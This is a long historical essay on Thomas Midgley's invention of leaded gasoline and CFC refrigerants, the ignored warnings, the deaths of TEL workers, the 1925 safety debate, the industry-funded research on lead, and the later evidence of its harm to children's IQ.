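# Thomas Midgley, leaded gasoline and CFCs as a lesson about hidden harms

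## What did Thomas Midgley invent, and what problems did it solve?

Thomas Midgley Jr. (1889–1944) was an American mechanical engineer who became one of the most honoured industrial chemists of his day. Working for General Motors (GM), he found in 1921 that tetraethyl lead (TEL) stops car engines from knocking. In 1928 he and a colleague developed the first widely used chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant. Both products sold around the world for decades. Lead from car exhaust damaged people's health, and CFCs thinned the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite Midgley when they argue that useful inventions can do unforeseen harm. Whether his career supports that argument depends partly on what the two compounds were for and what alternatives were available at the time.

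### Knock and tetraethyl lead

In a gasoline engine, the piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and a flame should then travel evenly across the cylinder. Smil (2023) explains in *Hitting the Books* that knock occurs when some of the remaining gas ignites by itself before the flame arrives, causing shock waves that rattle the cylinder walls, waste power and at worst melt the pistons. Raising the compression ratio, which squeezes the mixture harder, gets more work out of the same fuel but makes knock worse. Ford's Model T had a low ratio of just under 4 to 1.

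Charles Kettering, the inventor of the electric self-starter, had a personal interest in engine knock because drivers blamed the noise on his battery ignition. He hired Midgley for his laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, in 1916 and soon set him to work on the problem. Most engineers thought the fuel was catching fire before the spark. Midgley replaced part of a cylinder with quartz so he could film the flame, and found that the pressure jumped after the spark.

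Midgley found the first chemical that stopped engine knock while testing a mistaken theory. In his memoir *Thomas Midgley, Jr*, Kettering recalled that both men knew of a plant, the trailing arbutus, whose red-backed leaves grow under the snow. They wondered whether red fuel would absorb more heat and evaporate better. The laboratory had no suitable red dye that Saturday in December 1916, so Midgley used iodine, and the knock stopped. In later tests, red dyes had no effect but a colourless iodine compound worked. Iodine was too expensive and corrosive to sell, but the result showed that a small dose of the right chemical could prevent knock without redesigning the engine.

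For the next few years the team mostly tested whatever chemicals were at hand. GM absorbed the laboratory in 1919, and Kettering gave the group three to six months to find something or lose their jobs, according to Invention & Technology's *Thomas Midgley And The Law Of Unintended Consequences*. Aniline, a coal-tar chemical, kept the project alive that January, but it smelled unbearable. In April 1921 a tellurium compound proved 24 times as effective as aniline, but it reeked of garlic. The project's papers still stank seventeen years after the tellurium tests ended, when Midgley's assistant Thomas Boyd wrote up the work.

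Midgley then changed his method, plotting the results on a partial periodic table. He saw that, within a group of elements, the heavier ones tended to suppress knock better. Tin did well, and lead sits directly below it in the table. On 9 December 1921 his co-worker Carroll Hochwalt prepared a small amount of tetraethyl lead (TEL), and the test engine stopped knocking. Two or three grams per gallon, about one part in a thousand, were enough.

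TEL slows the reactions that make fuel ignite by itself. It breaks down in the heat of the cylinder and leaves a fine mist of lead oxide, whose particles remove the reactive fragments that would otherwise build up and make the unburnt fuel explode before the flame reached it. The lead oxide also caked onto valves and spark plugs, so fuel makers added a bromine compound that turned the lead into lead bromide, which left the engine with the exhaust and went into the street.

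Leaded gasoline went on sale in Dayton in February 1923 under the brand name Ethyl, for three cents a gallon more than ordinary gasoline. Kettering later estimated that two gallons of it did the work of three gallons without lead. He was not a neutral judge, and Invention & Technology notes that most of the gain went into quicker acceleration rather than fuel savings.

### Ethanol, the rival additive

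Tetraethyl lead was not the only way to stop engine knock. Kettering distinguished "low percentage" additives, such as iodine, from "high percentage" ones, chiefly benzene and ethanol (the alcohol in drinks), which had to make up ten to fifty per cent of the fuel. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik (1994) went through Midgley's office files, which became public only in 1991, and found that the laboratory had taken ethanol seriously from early on.

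In wartime tests of aviation fuels, pure ethanol was the best antiknock fuel. Midgley and Kettering rejected it for aircraft because it holds less energy, and a plane might have needed about a third more fuel for the same mission. The lower energy content mattered less for cars. In February 1920 Midgley applied for a patent on a blend of alcohol and gasoline. In October 1921, two months before the TEL result, he drove a car with a compression ratio of 7 to 1 from Dayton to Indianapolis on fuel containing 30 per cent alcohol. He told a meeting of automotive engineers there that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". The disadvantages were that it evaporated poorly, made engines hard to start and needed a binder to stay mixed with gasoline.

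Midgley still favored alcohol as a fuel after he had developed tetraethyl lead (TEL). In May 1922 he wrote to Kettering that alcohol was "unquestionably" the fuel of the future. He also advised Navy fliers planning to cross the Pacific to use a blend of gasoline, benzene and alcohol instead of leaded gasoline, which still fouled spark plugs and valves.

In April 1925, after TEL had killed workers who made it and come under public attack, Midgley told the American Chemical Society that it was, so far as science knew, "the only material available" for the job. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, calls such statements false, and it is hard to read the files any other way. Smil, who is less enthusiastic about ethanol, agrees that GM knew it had alternatives when it denied having any.

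The choice of lead is easier to defend than the denial, and GM's best argument is supply. A DuPont study of 1919 found that replacing all gasoline with ethanol would take 50 to 60 per cent of the country's grain and sugar crops; Boyd put the figure at 46 per cent of all foodstuffs. But an antiknock blend needs far less alcohol. Smil cites estimates that a 20 per cent blend would have used about 9 per cent of the grain and sugar harvest.

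Even so, the country did not have enough distilleries. Boyd put industrial alcohol production at roughly 100 million gallons a year and gasoline demand at 8.3 billion, so a nationwide 20 per cent blend would have needed nearly seventeen times the existing output. During Prohibition, GM's own laboratory had trouble getting alcohol to test. Midgley hoped to make alcohol from straw and corn stalks instead, but he estimated that it would cost two dollars a gallon. Smil notes that cheap ethanol from such waste was still not available by 2020.

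On cost, TEL won easily: a penny's worth treated a gallon.

Then there was control. Anyone with a still could make ethanol, and engineers everywhere already knew that it did not knock. Midgley's patent application covered one particular blend and would hardly have given GM a hold on alcohol in general. TEL was another matter. After meeting Kettering, the patent attorney Frank Howard warned Standard Oil of New Jersey that a producer with exclusive rights to an antiknock fuel could "absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". In March 1923 Midgley himself told Kettering that they could count on at least a fifth of the nation's gasoline, at three cents gross a gallon. With sales of about eight billion gallons a year, that comes to some $48 million. (Kovarik's figures are $60 million gross in the earlier paper and about $36 million in the later one.)

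Historians disagree about how much weight to give each of these. Jamie Kitman, writing in The Nation (2000), presents the rise of TEL as a war by oil and lead interests against ethanol, in which GM changed its mind for profit. Kovarik's account is more convincing for the early years, judging by the documents. Geologists expected American oil to run short within decades, and Kettering wanted TEL as a temporary measure to bring high-compression engines into general use. Those engines could switch to alcohol when the oil ran out. A DuPont legal history of 1936 also records this motive. New oil fields then removed the urgency, TEL turned out to be very profitable, and Kettering lost the argument inside the company.

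The wartime tests alone show that lead was not the only workable answer. An older line of writing, which Kovarik criticises, treats it as the only one and the search for it as model research. Nobody can settle how GM's managers weighed supply against profit in 1922 and 1923, since both favoured lead, and the laboratory notebooks and Ethyl's board minutes are not in any public archive. Kitman's account explains the denials of 1925 better than it explains the original choice of lead.

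### A refrigerant for the home

A refrigerator cools by evaporating a liquid inside a set of coils, which draws heat out of the cabinet, and then compressing the vapour back into a liquid. In the 1920s the usual liquid was ammonia, which is toxic and can explode. The main alternatives, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide, were little safer, and most households still used an icebox. GM had a stake in the problem through its Frigidaire division, which built just 365 refrigerators in 1921 and lost $2.5 million.

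In *Twice in a Lifetime*, one of his radio talks, Kettering said Frigidaire wanted a gas that would not burn, poison or irritate, and that would not be expensive. These four requirements concern the buyer and the people in the room, but not what the gas might do after it escaped outdoors.

In popular accounts, Midgley invented CFCs very quickly. Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* has him presenting the first CFC ever made only three days after receiving the task. This legend needs correcting, as the historian of chemistry Carmen Giunta (2006) suggests in the subtitle of *Thomas Midgley, Jr., and the invention of chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants*, "It ain't necessarily so". Midgley was busy with research on rubber and did not want the job, and Kettering needed a whole Saturday afternoon to persuade him. The important laboratory work took place in the autumn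 of 1928 at Ohio State University. The three-day figure comes from only one of several accounts, and in that account the three days begin after the team had reviewed the available data and planned the research.

Midgley went back to the periodic table and marked the elements that occur in known refrigerants. Flammability fell from left to right across the table and toxicity fell from bottom to top, which pointed to fluorine, in the top right corner. Chemists disliked fluorine because hydrofluoric acid dissolves glass and sodium fluoride kills insects. But the bond between carbon and fluorine looked very stable, and a compound that did not break down was unlikely to poison anyone. Midgley and the Belgian-born chemist Albert Henne made several such compounds and settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, which has one carbon atom, two chlorine atoms and two fluorine atoms. It boils at a convenient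 temperature, and GM later sold it as Freon.

Luck also helped. The team needed antimony trifluoride as a starting material, and Midgley thought the few bottles they obtained were probably the whole American supply. Kettering gave two accounts of what happened next. In the memoir, the chemists made three or four batches, and only the first did not kill the test animals. In the radio talk, they picked one of five one-ounce bottles at random, and the other four turned out to be bad. An impurity, not Freon itself, killed the animals. If the team had opened a bad bottle first, the guinea pig's death would have seemed to confirm the general expectation that fluorine compounds were toxic.

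Midgley demonstrated Freon at the American Chemical Society's meeting in 1930. He poured it into a bowl, let it boil, breathed in a lungful of the vapour and exhaled it gently over a lit candle, which went out. This showed that a brief exposure did not hurt him and that the gas did not burn. Animal tests went as far as replacing all the nitrogen in the air with Freon. These limited claims were right, and Freon was an improvement on ammonia in a kitchen. Its stability made it safe there but also let it drift intact to the stratosphere, a danger that chemists did not recognise until 1974.

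### How much of this was Midgley's own work

Both inventions used kinds of molecules that chemists had already made. Smil dates Karl Löwig's synthesis of TEL in Germany to 1853, and nobody found a commercial use for it for nearly seventy years. Salem Press describes how the Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts used metal fluorides to swap chlorine atoms for fluorine, and Midgley's group relied on his methods. Die Kälte's *Siebzig Jahre Sicherheit, Teil 2*, a German trade history, reports that Swarts made a chlorofluoromethane from carbon tetrachloride and antimony trifluoride around 1890, which would mean that Midgley's group did not make the first CFC. Midgley's talent was seeing possible uses for neglected compounds, and he had help with that too. Kettering suggested trying selenium, which led to tellurium, and Robert Wilson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the partial periodic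 table.

The historian Stuart Leslie treats Midgley as a case study in managed corporate research. Leslie gives much of the credit to how Kettering and GM's chief executive, Alfred Sloan, handled a talented man whose interests often strayed from the company's needs.

Three corporations helped turn TEL from a laboratory result into a mass product. DuPont, which owned more than a third of GM, worked out how to manufacture it on an industrial scale. Standard Oil of New Jersey had a cheaper process and a name that other oil companies respected. In August 1924 GM and Standard founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, with Kettering as president and Midgley as vice president and general manager. In 1929 less than 7 per cent of American gasoline contained TEL, but ten years later the share was close to 80 per cent. To produce Freon, GM and DuPont set up Kinetic Chemicals in 1930, again with Midgley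 as a vice president. After the Second World War manufacturers put CFCs into spray cans, a use that neither Midgley nor Kettering had thought of and that released far more gas than refrigerators did.

The story of Midgley as a lone genius is therefore mostly fiction, but the companies' role does not absolve him. He was an officer of both companies, wrote the profit estimate and told the public that lead had no substitute.

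Midgley's fellow chemists held him in high regard. He won the Nichols Medal for his antiknock work in 1922, before leaded gasoline went on sale, and the Perkin, Priestley and Willard Gibbs medals between 1937 and 1942. In 1944 he was president of the American Chemical Society. In his memoir, Kettering credited him with overcoming "the prejudice against the new product", meaning the fear that lead in gasoline would poison people. When Midgley died that November, strangled in a harness of pulleys he had designed to lift himself out of bed after polio, Orville Wright called him "a truly great citizen", as The New York Times' *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes* recounts. Most of the lead and nearly all of the CFCs entered the air after his death, and half a century later the environmental historian J. R. McNeill judged that Midgley had affected the atmosphere more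 than any other single organism in the history of the earth.

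## What was known about the danger of leaded gasoline in the 1920s?

Lead was already one of the best-documented industrial poisons when GM's chemists put it into fuel. Physicians had described its effects on painters, potters and printers for centuries, and the physician Alice Hamilton had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in a survey of Illinois workers. Scientists did not yet know whether about three grams of lead in each gallon of gasoline would hurt people outside the factories, but they raised the question within a year of Midgley's discovery.

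### Warnings before the first sale

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Assistant Surgeon General, A. M. Stimson, of "a serious menace to the public health". According to the historians Rosner and Markowitz in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), Clark's reasons were that tetraethyl lead had already poisoned several people who made it, and that lead dust would probably hang close to the ground on busy streets. Stimson wanted the US Public Health Service to run experiments. The director of the division responsible objected that these might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous. He preferred to ask the industry for data.

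A month later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to Pierre du Pont, who chaired both DuPont and GM, to ask whether anyone had considered public health. Cumming pointed out that lead poisoning often results from minute daily doses that accumulate. Midgley replied that GM had given the matter "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

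Other scientists wrote to Midgley and Kettering, and Kovarik names Reid Hunt of Harvard and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on war gases and car exhaust. A chemist in Germany called TEL "a creeping and malicious poison" and reported that it had killed a member of his dissertation committee. GM had invited Henderson to study the compound in 1922, but he asked for more independence than the company offered, and the company did not pursue the matter.

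By January 1923 Midgley was ill himself. He wrote that about a year of working with organic lead had affected his lungs and that he had to stop and get fresh air. He went to Florida to recover. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February.

GM paid for safety tests, but only after sales had begun. In September 1923 it signed an agreement under which the US Bureau of Mines would expose animals to exhaust fumes. Kettering asked the Bureau not to issue the usual progress reports to newspapers. From June 1924 the Bureau had to submit its manuscripts to GM for "comment and criticism", and two months later the new Ethyl corporation had "approval" added to those terms, which gave it a veto. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their own letters, in case one leaked.

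### The deaths and the press conference

Workers who made tetraethyl lead (TEL) began to die in September 1923. TEL is an oily liquid that dissolves in fat, so the body absorbs it through the skin as well as the lungs, and it attacks the brain. Victims hallucinated and became violent, whereas ordinary lead poisoning tends to develop slowly, with pallor, stomach cramps and sometimes a blue line on the gums. Workers called DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that were not there.

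In 1925 Midgley explained to a federal conference on leaded gasoline why his Dayton plant had missed the danger. Supervisors there had watched for the usual signs of lead poisoning, he said, but these appeared only after a man was seriously ill. His account is in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925).

That excuse no longer applied when Standard Oil opened its own TEL plant at Bayway, New Jersey, in 1924. DuPont engineers visited in September and judged the precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential company report that Kovarik cites. Between 26 and 30 October, five of the 49 workers died and 35 others developed severe symptoms. One supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard.

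There was no official count for the three sites. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group that investigated occupational disease, had counted 11 deaths and 149 poisonings by May 1925. Kovarik's later figures total at least 19 deaths: ten at DuPont, seven at Bayway and two at Dayton.

On 30 October 1924 Standard Oil presented Midgley to the press at its New York headquarters. He poured a clear liquid over his hands, dried them with a handkerchief and held a bottle under his nose for a minute. He insisted that brief exposure to the fumes could not have caused such injuries, and he blamed the victims for ignoring instructions. Under questioning he admitted that two men had died at Dayton and that doctors had more than 50 others under observation.

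His claim about brief exposure was probably true. In army tests reported that same month, the lethal dose on a dog's skin was about 0.3 millilitres per kilogram, which would correspond to roughly 20 millilitres for a 70-kilogram man. Prompt washing could save an animal even after a lethal dose, so a splash that Midgley wiped off was unlikely to kill him. But the men at Bayway had worked with TEL day after day, and Midgley understood the difference. At the same press conference, he said that workers elsewhere had failed to appreciate "the dangers of constant absorption of the fluid by their hands and arms". He had also been ill himself less than two years earlier, so washing his hands in TEL to reassure reporters seems to have been deliberate deception.

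Blaming the workers was hardly more justified. The county prosecutor concluded that many of the Bayway men did not know the risk, and he believed that some had no masks and had not been told to wear gloves.

Midgley most likely deceived the public about the danger in the factories, as he later did about substitutes for leaded gasoline, but had convinced himself that the exhaust was safe. Frank Howard of Standard Oil later recalled that Midgley had talked from the start about the lead in Dayton's tap water, and had argued that what mattered was the balance between how much lead the body takes in and how much it gets rid of. His colleagues seem to have thought this settled the question. The theory was convenient, but Midgley had no data for it, as he had told the Surgeon General in 1922.

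The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary results the day after the fifth Bayway death. It had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline 188 times over about eight months and had found no symptoms and no stored lead. Hamilton objected that the Bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let dust build up. Despite the Bureau's results, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, two weeks before a conference that the Surgeon General had called in Washington.

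### The argument of May 1925

The conference met for one day, on 20 May. Neither side disputed that concentrated TEL was dangerous to make, but they disagreed about whether the diluted fuel was dangerous too, and about who had to prove what.

Kettering opened by arguing that leaded gasoline was needed. He said that cars used only about 5 per cent of the energy in their gasoline, while national consumption would reach 12 billion gallons that year and 15 billion the next. High-compression engines could get at least 50 per cent more out of each gallon, he said, but they knocked on ordinary fuel. He mentioned alcohols as antiknock fuels in passing but gave the meeting no reason to think them practical. Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called TEL an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the companies should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

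Defenders of leaded gasoline drew their best evidence from two years of ordinary use. Motorists had bought about 300 million gallons since February 1923, and no doctor had confirmed a case of poisoning among them. Detroit health officials had interviewed 170 filling-station workers, most of whom had spilled the lead fluid or the fuel on themselves, and found nothing worse than temporary burning and skin blotches. Eleven Ohio cities reported no illness. A Navy officer described flying for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing in his face, and a medical examination afterward found nothing wrong. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist whom GM had brought in to study its sick workers, had examined 30 men with up to two years' exposure to the fuel and its exhaust and found no signs of lead poisoning.

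This was real evidence against rapid, obvious poisoning of the public, but slow poisoning could have been missed, as physicians at the conference explained. David Edsall of Harvard said that wherever people work with lead, only a few develop the recognisable disease, while many more suffer from anaemia or vague ill health. Henderson doubted that one ordinary doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case. He had seen doctors in Danbury, Connecticut, miss mercury poisoning in hat makers whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

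Emery Hayhurst, one of the reassuring witnesses, did not declare that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl when he presented the Ohio reports. A week earlier he had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a Public Health Service doctor who thought lead had no business in the human body, but that human progress could not continue under such restrictions. Needleman and Gee print the letter in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

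Hamilton spoke briefly. Lead was a slow and cumulative poison, she said, and its early symptoms were easy to miss. She did not know of any lead trade that had become entirely safe, even under medical supervision, and a factory was at least a place where someone could enforce rules. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" Henderson had made the same prediction to a meeting of safety engineers a month before. Poisoning would develop "so insidiously", he said, that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. (Needleman and Gee place these words at the May conference, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates them to 21 April.)

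The amount of lead was easy to work out. TEL weighs 1.66 grams per millilitre and is 64 per cent lead by weight, so the usual three millilitres per gallon contained about 3.2 grams of lead. If the whole national supply had been leaded in 1925, Kettering's figure of 12 billion gallons would have contained about 38,000 tonnes of lead. His figure was probably high. The $36 million that Kovarik gives for Midgley's 1923 profit estimate implies a market of only six billion gallons, but even that would have contained about 19,000 tonnes. At the conference, Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated 50,000 tons for the 15 billion gallons expected in 1926. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, but he thought that someone should first prove it would not, since the people breathing it could not protect themselves. An industrial hygienist from Pennsylvania replied that street cleaners would flush the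 lead into the sewers and it would settle on the river bottoms.

Nobody had measured how much lead people would inhale from exhaust. Henderson estimated half a milligram a day in heavy traffic, based on the carbon monoxide he had found in New York's streets, and thought that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. His estimate was rough and assumed that all the lead left the engine. He had also overstated the danger before. Kovarik writes in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* that Henderson had at first thought the public would be exposed to undiluted TEL, and had warned of mania on Fifth Avenue.

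Kehoe, by contrast, held that a product should stay in use until critics demonstrate harm, a position known as the Kehoe rule. He promised that the company would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard" from it or its exhaust. Until then, he argued, a material of such importance should not go "into the discard on the basis of opinions". In 1998, the geochemist Jerome Nriagu called the rule the paradigm of "show me the data".

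The rule has some merit, because most fears about new products come to nothing and abandoning a useful product means losing its benefits. But it works only if someone independent is looking for harm, has the money to do so, and can expect to find it before it has spread. In 1925 none of these conditions held. The Public Health Service had no power to ban TEL and little money to study it. Henderson pointed out that the law would have protected the public if gasoline had been a food.

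Two health officials proposed a resolution asking for sales to stop until a committee had reported. Howard objected "most strenuously" to the conference doing this. The delegates then agreed unanimously on a milder resolution, which called for a committee of seven experts and endorsed Ethyl's temporary suspension as wise.

### The expert committee's study

Edsall and Hunt, who had both expressed doubts about leaded gasoline, were among the seven. They had about seven months. Investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, in five groups: 77 drivers who used leaded gasoline and 36 who did not, 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it and 21 who did not, and 61 factory workers with known heavy exposure to lead dust. The factory workers were included to show what lead poisoning looked like on the same tests. The doctors checked the men for lead in their bodily waste, muscle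 weakness and stippling, a pattern of dark dots in red blood cells that is an early sign of lead absorption.

The committee found some stippling among the men exposed to leaded gasoline, but no clear case of lead poisoning. In January 1926 it concluded that there were "at present" no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use.

The study was a reasonable comparison of working men after about two years of exposure, but it included no children and could not detect an illness that takes ten years to appear. The estimate of exposure on the street, which relied on a test in Ethyl's own laboratory, was weaker. In that test, 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine and half of the rest ended up in the crankcase oil. Kovarik objects that lead would collect in an engine only for a while, and that the committee never measured the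 air in a street. Independent scientists who did so in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had assumed.

The committee members acknowledged most of these limits in writing. They warned that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us" and that longer exposure might lead to recognisable poisoning or chronic disease in susceptible people. They asked Congress to pay for continued research under the Surgeon General and said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". One member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, also recommended continuing the search for less poisonous additives, but the final report omitted this.

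The follow-up research never took place. The Public Health Service recommended a limit of three millilitres of TEL per gallon, Ethyl accepted it voluntarily, and sales resumed. By 1936 officials no longer repeated the committee's caution. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor that year to stop disparaging leaded gasoline, it described the fuel as "entirely safe to the health of [motorists] and to the public in general".

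The critics of 1925 were right about much of the danger. The factory deaths had proved the risk of acute poisoning. A century of experience with lead dust gave Hamilton, Henderson and Edsall good reason to predict that the public would be slowly poisoned, though they could not say how severely. They did not foresee that small amounts of lead would damage children's brains, which later proved to be the most important harm. Doctors already knew that children could die from chewing lead paint, but no one had measured the effects of much smaller amounts on children without obvious symptoms. The debate was mostly about mechanics, drivers and crowds in city traffic, and the critics expected the illness they knew from lead workers.

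### Kehoe's laboratory

With no public money for research, the work was left to Kehoe. Ethyl, GM and DuPont gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory named after Kettering at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe directed it while he was also Ethyl's medical director. For about forty years, most of what doctors knew about lead and health came from him and his colleagues.

Kehoe based his position on a result he had presented in 1925. He had tested ten men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, a city where he said leaded gasoline had never been sold, and had found lead in the excreta of all of them. Edsall told him he must have made a technical error or overlooked some exposure. Aub had examined bones from 26 amputations and found lead in only seven, mostly from people who turned out to have had contact with it.

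Kehoe may have been right that lead was common, since Americans of the time swallowed it from pipes, paint and soldered food cans. But he wrongly inferred that because lead was common, it was natural and therefore harmless. He later looked for people far from industry in a farming village outside Mexico City, and found lead in their food, utensils and excreta. But utensils are manufactured, so finding lead in them doesn't show how much lead is natural.

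Kehoe drew four claims from such work: that it is natural for people to absorb lead, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. To find the threshold, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured doses of lead, sometimes for years. He set it at a blood lead level of 80 micrograms per decilitre for adults and 60 for children. These were roughly the levels at which a doctor could see symptoms, so he was assuming that lead did no harm unless an examination could detect it. Edsall had rejected that assumption in 1925, but Kehoe's figures remained the standard for diagnosing lead poisoning until 1980.

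Under the Kehoe rule, critics had to demonstrate harm, but the only group with the money to look for it worked for the companies that sold the product. A Public Health Service official later called it "extremely unusual in medical research" for one small group to do all the work on a subject. Kehoe seems to have believed his results, and he published many careful measurements. His claim about natural lead stood until the geochemist Clair Patterson refuted it in 1965, and Kehoe's influence lasted longer. When the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limiting lead in gasoline on health grounds, in February 1972, the official in charge had difficulty finding scientists who would publicly support the plan, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

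## How did the harm from lead and CFCs come to light, and how large was it?

The first serious test of Robert Kehoe's claim that lead in the human body was natural came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was trying to date the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the mix of lead isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) in a meteorite can be used to calculate its age. When Patterson began measuring tiny amounts of lead at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s, his readings were far too high because lead from the air, the glassware and the chemicals contaminated his samples. He spent years removing it, built an exceptionally clean laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, and in 1956 published an age for the Earth of 4.55 billion years, which geologists still accept almost unchanged.

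### Typical lead and natural lead

Patterson could now measure amounts of lead so small that other laboratories' own contamination hid them. In seawater, he found much more lead near the surface than in the depths. The ocean takes centuries to mix, so the lead near the surface had to be recent.

In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), Patterson argued that experts on lead had confused "typical" levels with "natural" ones. Nearly all Americans had the levels these experts found, but nobody had shown that those levels were natural. Patterson estimated the natural level from the lead in rocks, soil and water, and from how much of it would reach people who had never smelted metal. Americans of his day seemed to carry about a hundred times that amount.

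The estimate rested on a series of assumptions, but later estimates were even further from Kehoe's. The review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives a pre-industrial blood lead level of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre, which makes Kehoe's threshold for adults about 5,000 times higher. Polar ice provided more direct evidence. In 1969 Patterson and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had risen about 200-fold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940. Smelters could account for the early rise, but the steep rise after 1940 coincided with the spread of leaded gasoline.

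Kehoe had refereed the 1965 paper and recommended publishing it, apparently expecting its faults to discredit Patterson. He still had one reasonable reply, which was that Patterson had shown that people were contaminated but not that they were ill.

### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, supplied the missing evidence in 1979. His team measured lead in baby teeth, which store it for years, because a blood test mostly reflects the past few weeks. They asked first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts, for the teeth they shed, and collected them from more than 2,300 children. The team compared 58 children with high lead in their teeth against 100 with low lead. None had symptoms a doctor would have recognised as lead poisoning.

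After the researchers adjusted for differences between the families, the high-lead group averaged 102.1 on an IQ test and the low-lead group averaged 106.6. Teachers who did not know the lead results also rated over 2,000 of the children on traits such as distractibility, and the ratings worsened steadily as lead levels rose.

A study of this kind cannot rule out that some other feature of the children's homes lowered their scores. The psychologists Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, who both appeared as experts for the lead industry, attacked Needleman's choice of children and his statistics. The dispute led to a misconduct inquiry, which found errors but no misconduct. The result has held up because others repeated it. According to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, Needleman and a colleague combined twelve later studies in 1990 and found strong evidence of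 impaired thinking at blood lead levels far below the official threshold of the 1970s. Lead also caused learning problems in monkeys, in experiments where researchers could decide which animals received it.

Later studies also undermined the idea of a safe threshold. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* describes a study that followed young children for five years. The study estimated that IQ fell by 7.4 points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but by only 2.5 more points between 10 and 30. If these estimates are right, lead does the most damage per microgram at low levels, and Kehoe had been looking for harm at levels that were too high.

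### Taking lead out of gasoline

American refiners began to remove lead before Needleman published, at first mainly to protect catalytic converters. Carmakers, including GM, which had introduced leaded gasoline, fitted these devices to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. The converters clean exhaust by passing it over platinum, but lead coats the platinum and ruins it. From July 1974, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required larger filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline.

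The EPA had also issued a limit on health grounds in 1973. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled five to four that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving actual harm. The decision reversed the Kehoe rule in American law on fuel additives, half a century after the Washington conference.

A national health survey then happened to show that as refiners cut the lead they put into gasoline by about 55 per cent between 1976 and 1980, average blood lead fell by about 37 per cent. Exposure was still very high. *Environmental lead risk* reports that 99.8 per cent of young children in that survey had blood lead levels above 5. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control lowered its reference value to 3.5, a level that, according to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, only the top 2.5 per cent of American children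 aged one to five exceed.

Some of the fall occurred because manufacturers were also taking lead out of paint and food cans. An Italian experiment measured gasoline's contribution more directly. In the late 1970s, researchers arranged for refiners supplying the Turin area to use lead with a distinctive isotope ratio, and tracked it in residents' blood. Gasoline accounted for about a quarter of the lead in city dwellers' blood and roughly half that share in the countryside. The share was probably larger in the United States, judging by how closely blood lead followed fuel sales there.

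The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from January 1996. Poorer countries took longer. Innospec, the British-American company that had become the last major maker of TEL, admitted in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Small piston-engine aircraft still use leaded fuel, because many of their high-compression engines would knock without it. The final American transition plan keeps 2030 as the goal for unleaded aviation fuel but leaves the detailed schedules unsettled (Ryan 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). Alaska's target is 2032 (Ryan 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas*). One San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years even though it also stocked an unleaded one (Walsh 2026, *San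 Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*). At the usual maximum of about 2.1 grams of lead a gallon, that fuel would contain about two tonnes of lead.

### Counting the damage from lead

The best-known estimate for a single country comes from Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben, in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022). They used national blood surveys from 1976 onward, estimated children's blood lead for earlier decades from gasoline consumption, and converted the levels into lost IQ points. They concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each, and nearly six each for those born in the late 1960s. More than 170 million people had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre as small children.

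The blood levels for the oldest groups are reconstructions. Blood tests also detect lead from paint and pipes, so gasoline did not cause all of the lost IQ points. The order of magnitude is still credible, because the surveys show directly that nearly every child of the late 1970s had a blood level above 5 micrograms per deciliter. A loss of 2.6 points would not be noticeable in one person, which helps explain how doctors missed it.

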